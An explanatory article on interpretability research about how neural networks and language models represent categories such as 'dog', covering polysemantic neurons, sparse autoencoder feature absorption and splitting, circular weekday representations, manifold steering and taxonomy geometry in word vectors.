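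One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both a prompt about a password-cracking tool and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not explain the connection between these seemingly unrelated inputs. But in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. So a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can have one simple effect. This neuron seems to represent a name rather than a category of people, which makes it more like a word than most neurons in InceptionV1.

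The 1 percent figure covers what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so a neuron could add one concept with its positive activations and an unrelated one with its negative activations without being counted. The J-lens can also miss things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that its average includes some very noisy text positions, and they found that an improved version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

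### How many neurons one prediction needs

If each category had its own neuron, a network would need only a few neurons for any one input. Tigges and colleagues tested something close to this by setting all but the most active neurons to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer had 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 most active for each token, or 7.8 percent, raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

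inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether this holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and it measured how many neurons each one had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Seventeen of them were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

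The number rose in all four dense families, including sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. The smaller increases are partly because those families cover a narrower range of sizes. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest Granite model has only four times as many.

The result for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are included. Tigges and colleagues left the "shared expert", which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included its neurons, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under the original rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to few distinct tokens largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering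 algorithm instead made the neurons look almost as selective. But inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, since 286,000 neurons could each have one. But they make it hard to see how anyone could understand a prediction by reading its neurons. At ten words per neuron, a full account of a single token would take almost three million words.

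A model needs far fewer neurons for a narrower task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They kept the neurons that mattered most for the choice between a singular and a plural verb and replaced the rest with their average activations. Keeping about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons preserved the model's preference almost perfectly. This test covered only the choice of verb form, whereas the Gemma 3 measurement covered nearly all of the model's ability to predict the next token.

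Arora and colleagues also give a reason to expect neurons to be meaningful units. A layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the result depends on which axes the information lies along. For example, setting negative numbers to zero turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes about (2.8, 1.4), which has no negative numbers, so rotating it back gives (3, −1) again. Training can take advantage of this difference by lining features up with neurons. Consistent with this explanation, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the individual numbers in the layer's output, where no such function applies.

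### Why a readable neuron is not yet a symbol

A neuron's output is graded. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector, so an activation of 4 adds twice as much as an activation of 2. Words aren't graded in this way, since printing "dog" in larger letters doesn't change its meaning. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. This makes neurons somewhat more like switches, although the strength of an activation still matters above the 97th percentile.

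The link between a neuron and a category can also change. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes a neuron that detected dogs in a network trained to recognise objects, then detected waterfalls after the network was retrained on scenes. The neuron resembles a symbol in that nothing about its place in the layer ties it to dogs. But its output vector need not be arbitrary, because neurons for cats and dogs can add similar vectors, which keeps the two categories close together.

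A single category also depends on many neurons, and the neurons that respond mainly to it may not be the most important. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much accuracy fell. Neurons that responded mainly to one category, such as cats, were no more important than neurons with no obvious pattern of response. Meta AI (2020) found that classifiers could work well, and sometimes better, when training reduced how much neurons specialised in one category. Both studies used older image classifiers, but recent language models spread information in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

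A dog neuron alone also can't show whether the dog is chasing or being chased, so the network has to combine it with other information. Even for a task as simple as detecting harmful text, the neurons Shone and Dunlap selected usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels account for some of the difference, but combinations of neurons may also contain useful information. Cammarata acknowledges that it is unclear how much these combinations matter.

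## Whether categories are built from separate features or continuous shapes

Even if no single neuron stands for "dog", a single direction in activation space might. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activation vector is roughly a sum of such directions:

$$h \approx f_1v_1 + f_2v_2 + f_3v_3 + \dots$$

Each $v_i$ is the fixed direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly the input shows that feature. For a photograph of a dog asleep in the snow, the values of $f_i$ for "dog", "sleeping" and "snow" would be large, and almost all the others would be zero. If superposition occurs, there can be more features than neurons.

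Researchers use the term "linear representation hypothesis" for claims of very different strength. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all features this way. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind draws nearly the same distinction in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* and considers the weak version well supported. Smith adds that many projects assume each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If this assumption and the strong version were both true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what a network represents, and "dog" could be one item on the list.

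### How an autoencoder builds a dictionary

Researchers usually look for these directions with a second network, the sparse autoencoder. They first run the network they are studying on many inputs and save the vectors $h$ from one layer. The autoencoder multiplies each vector by a matrix $E$ and sets negative results to zero, which gives a long list of activations $z$, one for each entry in its dictionary. It then multiplies each activation by the direction of its entry and adds the results to get a reconstruction, $Dz$. Training adjusts $E$ and $D$ to minimise

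$$\|h-Dz\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some newer designs drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of nonzero activations.

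People or language models then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. The result resembles a vocabulary in that only a few entries are active for any one input, and an entry's number in the list has nothing to do with its meaning. The entry's direction can still be related to its meaning, as a neuron's output vector can.

### Dogs that go missing from "animal"

When one category includes another, the sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary that leaves the broader category's entry inactive for members of the narrower one. *Broken Latents* uses the example of "animal" and "dog", where "animal" should be active whenever "dog" is. Suppose a layer represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (1, 1), where the first number stands for "animal" and the second for "dog". A dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both to reconstruct a dog, each with an activation of 1, so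 the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only the second, with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is $1.41\lambda$.

Both dictionaries reconstruct cats and dogs perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" entry activates for cats but not for dogs, which the encoder can achieve by subtracting the second number from the first. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and proves more generally that, as a specific entry encodes more of what a general entry would otherwise encode, the reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls.

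Someone labelling the "animal" entry would see cats, horses and cows, and could easily overlook that dogs are missing. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a similar entry that activates for every female name except Lily. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* predicts the problem wherever features occur together, and nearly every concept is connected to another.

A larger dictionary can also represent breeds with fewer active entries. If a layer represents a greyhound as "dog" plus "greyhound", one combined entry can replace the two separate ones. Once every breed has a combined entry, the "dog" entry is no longer needed, and the dictionary represents dogs only as a collection of breeds. This is called feature splitting, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines as replacing one broad entry with several narrower ones that barely overlap.

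Real dictionaries do split categories into narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three entries replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on photographs of ten dog breeds, where the entries shown each picked out one breed. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on a different description of how the network processed each photograph, the entries divided the dogs more finely, each picking out a breed with its head in one position.

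One remedy is to build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) does this with a "dog" entry that switches on a second, smaller autoencoder for breeds, so "corgi" can't be active unless "dog" is. This keeps "dog" from being inactive when the input is a corgi. But because the design imposes the hierarchy, finding it in the dictionary is weak evidence that the original network has one.

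### Whether there is a right number of entries

Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with room for nine entries could instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle". Similarly, a dictionary could represent 20 breeds of dog in 10 poses with 30 entries, one for each breed and each pose, or with 200, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the 200, because each photograph then needs one active entry instead of two. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every training example and would explain nothing.

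*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether the entries of large dictionaries are basic units. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions broke down into a few parts that resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries. So besides adding rarer features, a larger dictionary has some entries that combine features a smaller dictionary lists separately.

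Existing dictionaries may also be much too small. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Chris Olah described a dictionary of 13 million features for the company's language model Claude. It had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, most too rare to find with the methods of the time.

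Smith objects that this assumes each piece of knowledge has its own direction. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith points out that a system can move chess knights correctly without any part that represents the rule explicitly, as long as its parts together produce legal moves. Harnad's thermostat is a simpler example. If some of a network's knowledge is like this, no dictionary, however large, will contain an entry for it.

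These results make it doubtful that a network has one correct list of features. The number of entries in a dictionary seems to depend partly on how finely a researcher wants to divide the inputs, so an entry for "dog" doesn't show that "dog" is a basic unit of the network's representation.

### Days and months in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that not every feature lies along a line. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions and that no rotation can break into simpler parts. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other at every point. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they count as two features. The breed of a dog would also break into simpler parts if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active at a time.

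To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then plotted the vectors each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

The researchers then tested whether language models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right. They then moved a day's vector to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's.

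The circles probably come from patterns in ordinary text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A simple model that learns word vectors from such frequencies should then give month number $m$ the coordinates

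$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle, which dominates because $a_1$ is larger than $a_2$ and the later amplitudes. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

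In his updates, Olah replied to Engels and colleagues that Anthropic's earlier definition had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Behaving linearly means that the network combines features by adding their vectors, and that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. A circle contradicts the idea that features are separate lines, but it can still behave linearly, since each point on it gives a direction that the network can scale and add to others.

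Olah also suggested how to tell a continuous shape from separate features that happen to form a ring. Finding that a network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of continuity. Engels and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on" moved a day's vector towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

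### Curves that a dictionary breaks up

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) makes a broader case for continuous shapes. It shows a curve of words in a language model, ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along, and "wire" is near the other end. A sparse autoencoder needed 23 entries to reconstruct this curve. The automatic labels for these entries included words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles. A reader who saw these labels one at a time would not guess that the entries had to do with rhyme.

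The sparsity penalty helps to explain this too. Two entries along the axes can reconstruct a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 with activations of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. A single entry that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. So if the dictionary has room, training favours many entries around the circle, each covering a small part, over a few that describe the whole.

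Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders handle curved shapes in general. An autoencoder's dictionary captures a shape compactly if the same few entries reconstruct every point on it, and shatters the shape if different entries cover different parts with almost no overlap. The researchers called the intermediate case, where many partly redundant entries overlap, dilution. On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, the result depended on how many entries could be active at once, and compact capture worked best with about four.

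They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and analysed only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. Shapes such as the curve of years showed dilution, meaning that the reconstruction kept improving long after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Some entries for years activated on years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a plainer example, in which an entry labelled as cold weather covers one end of a temperature curve and one labelled as extreme heat covers the other.

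The dictionary still contains the information about the shape, so researchers can try to reconstruct the shape from separate entries. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by whether one being active made another more or less likely to be active. This recovered known shapes for temperature and colour, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly, but the comparison used only three entries from each of three shapes. Bhalla and colleagues consider the whole approach a workaround until better tools exist.

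### Following the curve or cutting across it

A shape that appears in a plot may have no effect on what the network does. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape matters by moving activation vectors either along a smooth curve through the average vectors for the days of the week or along a straight line. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 radii from the centre, far from every day.

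Researchers steered layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B along a curve or a straight line in 50 steps while the model answered questions about days, months, letters and ages. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

To measure how unnatural the answers were, the researchers also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. They then calculated the distance from each steered output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on that curve:

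$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The distance between certainty about Monday and an even split between Monday and Tuesday is about 0.35. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 in a straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49, respectively. Over all four tasks, steering in a straight line was about 2.8 times worse.

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The vectors for different positions of the car formed a curve that folded back near itself. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line made the car blur or seem to be in several places before it jumped to its destination. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance between the network's outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. But the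 researchers calculated these "outputs" from the same activation vectors, so the correlations are weaker evidence than the blurred cars, which appeared in pictures that the rest of the network produced.

### Seven days or a continuous week

The best-known of these curves may not be as continuous as it appears. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment in Llama 3.1 8B but steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, much as in the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a change there affects the answer almost directly. After a change at layer 2, later layers can still move a vector that lies between two days towards one of them.

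Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the space between two days might represent, such as the time of day, as in Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday. They gave the model sentences with 22 different hours on each day of the week. Late hours moved a day towards the next one, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as far. When the model had to predict what time a train leaves, moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large move away from the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model did represent the time of day, but not along the ring.

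When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards along it, rather than into the space between the two days. In ordinary web text, the vectors for each day looked widely scattered, but most of this scatter came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

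Part of the stepwise pattern came from the output words for the days themselves, though a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded them. Days are also separate items to begin with, so colours or temperatures might behave differently. Still, this is strong evidence that a ring in a plot can consist of seven nearly discrete states. Neighbouring days lie next to each other, so the weekdays combine the near-discrete states predicted by the symbolic account with the arrangement by similarity predicted by the geometric account.

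A network can represent something as a continuous shape without using the whole shape. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen represents numbers on a curve but compares them along a single straight direction.

### What suits cats and dogs

Cats and dogs are largely separate alternatives, since few animals fall in between, but a dog's age and the angle of its head vary continuously. Breeds are harder to classify as separate or continuous. Engels and colleagues used them as an example of separate alternatives, but some breeds look much more alike than others, and crossbreeds lie in between.

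A network can use both kinds of structure at once. Bhalla and colleagues describe a general model in which an activation vector is a sum of points from several shapes:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is a position on shape $i$, such as the angle of a head, and $f_i$ gives the vector for that position. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case where every shape is a straight line from the origin, so each term is one feature direction multiplied by a strength. For a dog looking left, one term could be a fixed "dog" vector and another a point on a curve of head positions. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and don't claim that real networks fit it exactly.

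Work by Karkada and colleagues gives a reason to expect such a mixture, at least in language models. Continuous variables, such as the time of year, produce curves in word vectors. They also describe an earlier result that discrete variables that are only weakly linked produce directions that can be added together. An animal's species is closer to a discrete variable, and its age is closer to a continuous one.

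The experiment with weekdays suggests a way to test this in an image classifier. Researchers could generate images of a cat and a dog in the same pose against the same background, subtract one activation vector from the other, and repeat this for other poses. If the network represents species and pose as separate vectors that add together, the difference should be the same in every pose. If the difference changes with pose, the network represents a cat's pose differently from a dog's, and no single "dog" direction will work equally well for all photographs.

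For visual categories, one direction may be too crude a description. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a cone around the average direction of the example images for each of 1,000 visual concepts, and set limits on the vectors' lengths. These regions contained about 94 percent of new examples. But in tests with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, an average of only 50 to 55 percent of the images inside a region showed the concept, little better than chance. This is partly because each region had to reach the most distant example, so one odd photograph could make it much too wide. Such a cone can contain nearly all the dogs and nearly all the cats, even in a layer where a flat boundary separates them well.

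### Searching for an unwanted concept

Suppose someone wants to find out whether a model represents dogs and, if it does, to remove that representation. If the model's content is a list of separate features, the obvious method is to find the entry labeled "dog" in the dictionary of features and delete it. Smith notes that some researchers have proposed checking a whole model for safety this way, by listing all its features and examining each one.

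Splitting and absorption make this less reliable. The dictionary may have no "dog" entry, only entries for dozens of breeds, and an entry labelled "dog" may not activate for greyhounds. Checking the inputs that activate an entry won't reveal the ones it misses, so the searcher has to start from examples of the concept and count how often the entry activates. In the same July 2024 updates, a team at Anthropic described doing this by having Claude pick out relevant passages from 160,000 snippets of text for each concept. For one of the four concepts they tried, the Golden Gate Bridge, this produced too few passages to be useful, and unwanted concepts may be just as rare.

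If the concept is a continuous shape, deleting one entry removes only part of it. A model without its "extreme heat" entry can still represent weather that is merely hot, and neighbouring entries may still represent much of what was deleted. Removing the whole concept requires finding the whole group of entries and removing the space they span. Changing the concept rather than removing it also requires choosing a suitable path, because a straight line may produce vectors that the model can't handle.

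Whether categories are built from separate features or continuous shapes matters less when researchers know exactly what they are looking for. As Olah points out, any fixed point on a curved shape still corresponds to a direction, so a probe trained on examples of that one property can work in either case. The distinction matters much more when researchers search for concepts nobody has thought of, because they have only the labels to guide them, and labels can mislead, as did the one about triangles on the rhyme curve.

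## How language models place dogs among mammals and animals

A taxonomy is a typical symbolic structure. Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so every dog is an animal. Someone who learns that a numbat is a mammal can conclude that it is an animal without knowing what a numbat looks like.

A language model might instead represent a taxonomy in the arrangement of its vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed that each step down the taxonomy adds a component at right angles to the components above it.

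### A vector for "is an animal"

Park and colleagues studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. By then the model has turned the text so far into one vector, $\ell$. It also has a fixed output vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of each token is

$$P(y)=\frac{e^{\,\ell\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\,\ell\cdot g(y')}}$$

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ changes the logarithm of the odds between two tokens by the difference between their vectors' dot products with $v$.

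Adding a vector for "is an animal" should make animal words more likely. Park and colleagues also require that it not change the probabilities of animal words relative to one another. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "owl", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word's vector and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero with every other word's vector.

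Under this definition, a penguin is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Membership is all or nothing, as in the classical view of categories, so this vector does not represent the differences in typicality that Rosch measured. Park and colleagues expected real models to meet the definition only approximately, with animal words clustered closely around a single value.

These conditions determine the vector's direction but not its length. Park and colleagues chose the length so that the vector's dot product with each member equals the square of that length, which lets them add and subtract category vectors.

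### Cat, dog and bird in three dimensions

Suppose a small model has the following output vectors.

| Token | Output vector | Dot product with "animal", (1, 0, 0) | Dot product with "mammal", (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 1.41) | 1 | 2 |
| Dog | (1, 1, −1.41) | 1 | 2 |
| Bird | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both category vectors meet the definition. Adding the animal vector to $\ell$ multiplies the odds of each animal word relative to "truck" by about 2.7 and leaves the odds among the three animals unchanged.

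The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the animal vector is zero, so the two are at right angles. Adding this step favours "cat" and "dog" over "bird" without favouring either over the other. The step from "mammal" to "cat", (0, 0, 1.41), is at right angles to both the animal vector and the step from "animal" to "mammal". Park and colleagues proved that any vectors meeting their definition have these right angles.

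They represent a set of alternatives, such as "mammal, bird, fish or reptile", by a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of the alternatives. With only mammals and birds, the polytope is the line from (1, 1, 0) to (1, −1, 0). Every point on this line has a first entry of 1, so moving along it changes the kind of animal but not how strongly the vector represents "animal". Three alternatives normally give a triangle and four a tetrahedron. The corners need not be evenly spaced, whereas in neural collapse they are.

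### Which angles count

A model's behaviour does not determine the angles between its output vectors. Doubling the first entry of every output vector and halving the first entry of every $\ell$ changes the angles but leaves all the probabilities the same. Anyone who reports right angles therefore has to say how they measured them.

Park and colleagues want properties that can vary independently to be at right angles. A writer can choose between "king" and "queen" separately from the choice between English and French, for example, so those two directions should be perpendicular. They call a measure with this property a causal inner product and estimate it by a transformation called whitening:

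$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr)$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the token's original output vector and $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ is the average over the vocabulary. The covariance matrix, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, describes how much the entries vary and how they vary together. After whitening, the output vectors have the same spread in every direction. Whitening matters because the predicted right angles did not appear when Park and colleagues measured ordinary angles.

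### More than 900 categories from WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones, so "dog" leads up to "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues counted a word as a member of every set above it. They kept the sets with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

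For each category, the researchers looked for a direction along which members score nearly alike and differently from other words. They estimated the direction from 70 percent of the members and tested it on the rest. They scaled the scores so that a perfect member gets 1. The held-out members averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out members also scored about 0.

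They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal". The log odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 170. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average. Individual pairs of words varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 3.4. These figures follow from the output vectors alone, so they do not show whether earlier layers use the categories.

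Across the hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero, as predicted. Categories with a common parent also tended to have similar vectors. The results for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

### Right angles for toasters and penguins

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Using the original code, they first tested emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. The joy words scored around zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect negative scores for opposite emotions. They then made up five groups of about 100 unrelated words each, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These groups gave similar plots, with the same apparent right angles and polytopes.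 The real animal categories also gave similar plots when random numbers replaced Gemma's output vectors.

To see how this can happen in the toy example, suppose we invent the category "cat or bird" with the vector (1, −0.33, 0.47). Its dot product is 1.33 with both "cat" and "bird" and 0 with "dog". Its squared length is also 1.33, so it meets the definition as well as "mammal" does. The step from "animal" to this category is (0, −0.33, 0.47), which is again at right angles to the animal vector.

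Any grouping works here because the three animal words are at right angles to one another. Golechha and colleagues point out that whitening can make all the output vectors perpendicular if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, so its vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02. Polytopes are even easier to find, since three random points almost always form a triangle.

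In a reply, Park accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that added several, including the shuffled vectors. Park also objected that the emotion plot did not use a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68. The emotion vectors therefore did not form the right angle that the theory predicts for a parent and child. However, the vectors for joy and sadness were still slightly similar, so reversing the sadness vector would be a poor way to produce joy.

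One of the new baselines replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from zero. This helps answer the argument from high dimensions, because nearly perpendicular category vectors do not by themselves produce the predicted right angle between a parent and the step to its child. If two vectors are perpendicular and have equal length, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the first.

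Overlapping word lists produce the right angles. In the original comparison, every mammal word was also in the animal list, and the right angles remained even when the researchers shuffled the output vectors. The invented category "cat or bird" produces right angles for the same reason. Its vector is a weighted average of the vectors for "cat" and "bird", which both have a first entry of 1, so the average does too.

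Park and colleagues therefore estimated each category from its own random 70 percent of words, so that a child's words no longer all appeared in its parent's list. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. A simple calculation gives a similar expected cosine, about −0.24, if every word has a random vector, each category's vector is the average of its sampled words, and a child has half as many words as its parent. Real categories can avoid this shift because their members have something in common, so different samples of animal words have similar averages.

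This control shows that the categories are more than arbitrary word lists, as the test on held-out words had already suggested. The right angle is less informative because the method is designed to find a direction along which all animals score alike. If mammals score the same as other animals on it, the step from "animal" to "mammal" will have almost no component in that direction.

The similarity between categories with a common parent is better evidence that the layout follows the taxonomy. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the vectors, and it is also absent from the toy example, whose mammal and bird vectors are perpendicular. The polytopes remain weak evidence. Park defends them in a reply as a consequence of giving category vectors a length, so they are a way to describe a set of alternatives rather than a discovery about Gemma.

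### A taxonomy from word counts

Even a layout that follows the taxonomy may come from something simpler than a representation of "is a kind of". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive much of such a layout from how often words appear near each other. They use the same approach that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months.

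Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together in a text, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the probabilities of each word on its own. Nava and Wyart start from the matrix

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. The matrix largely determines the vectors of word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. The main axes of those vectors are the matrix's eigenvectors, each of which assigns a number to every word. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how much the words vary along that axis.

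Nava and Wyart assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet and that it shrinks as this number grows. "Tree" and "plant", for example, appear together more often than "tree" and "organism". In real text the average does fall with distance, roughly exponentially, though individual pairs of words deviate from it. The curve they fitted is

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

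where $d$ is the number of steps. This gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps, 0.05 for three and 0.01 for four.

The theorem concerns taxonomies in which every category divides into two branches of the same shape. Swapping the two branches under any category leaves all the distances, and therefore the matrix, unchanged. Nava and Wyart proved that, as a result, each of the matrix's axes either depends only on how general a word is or contrasts the two branches under a single category. Among the leading contrasts, those between broad branches have larger eigenvalues than those between narrow ones.

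Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The eigenvalue for the contrast between birds and fish is a word's value with itself minus its value with the other word, 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. To contrast flowers and trees with birds and fish, we add a word's value with its neighbour on the same side and subtract its values with the two words on the other side, which are small because those words are far away. The total is 1.97 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.01, or about 2.11. Including "plant" and "animal" raises the eigenvalue to 2.71. The vectors therefore vary more between plants and animals than between birds and fish.

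Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word taxonomies sampled from WordNet, leaving out words with more than one meaning among the candidates. They compared the predicted axes with those of word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors. Both matched the prediction much better than with shuffled labels, for taxonomies of thinking as well as of organisms.

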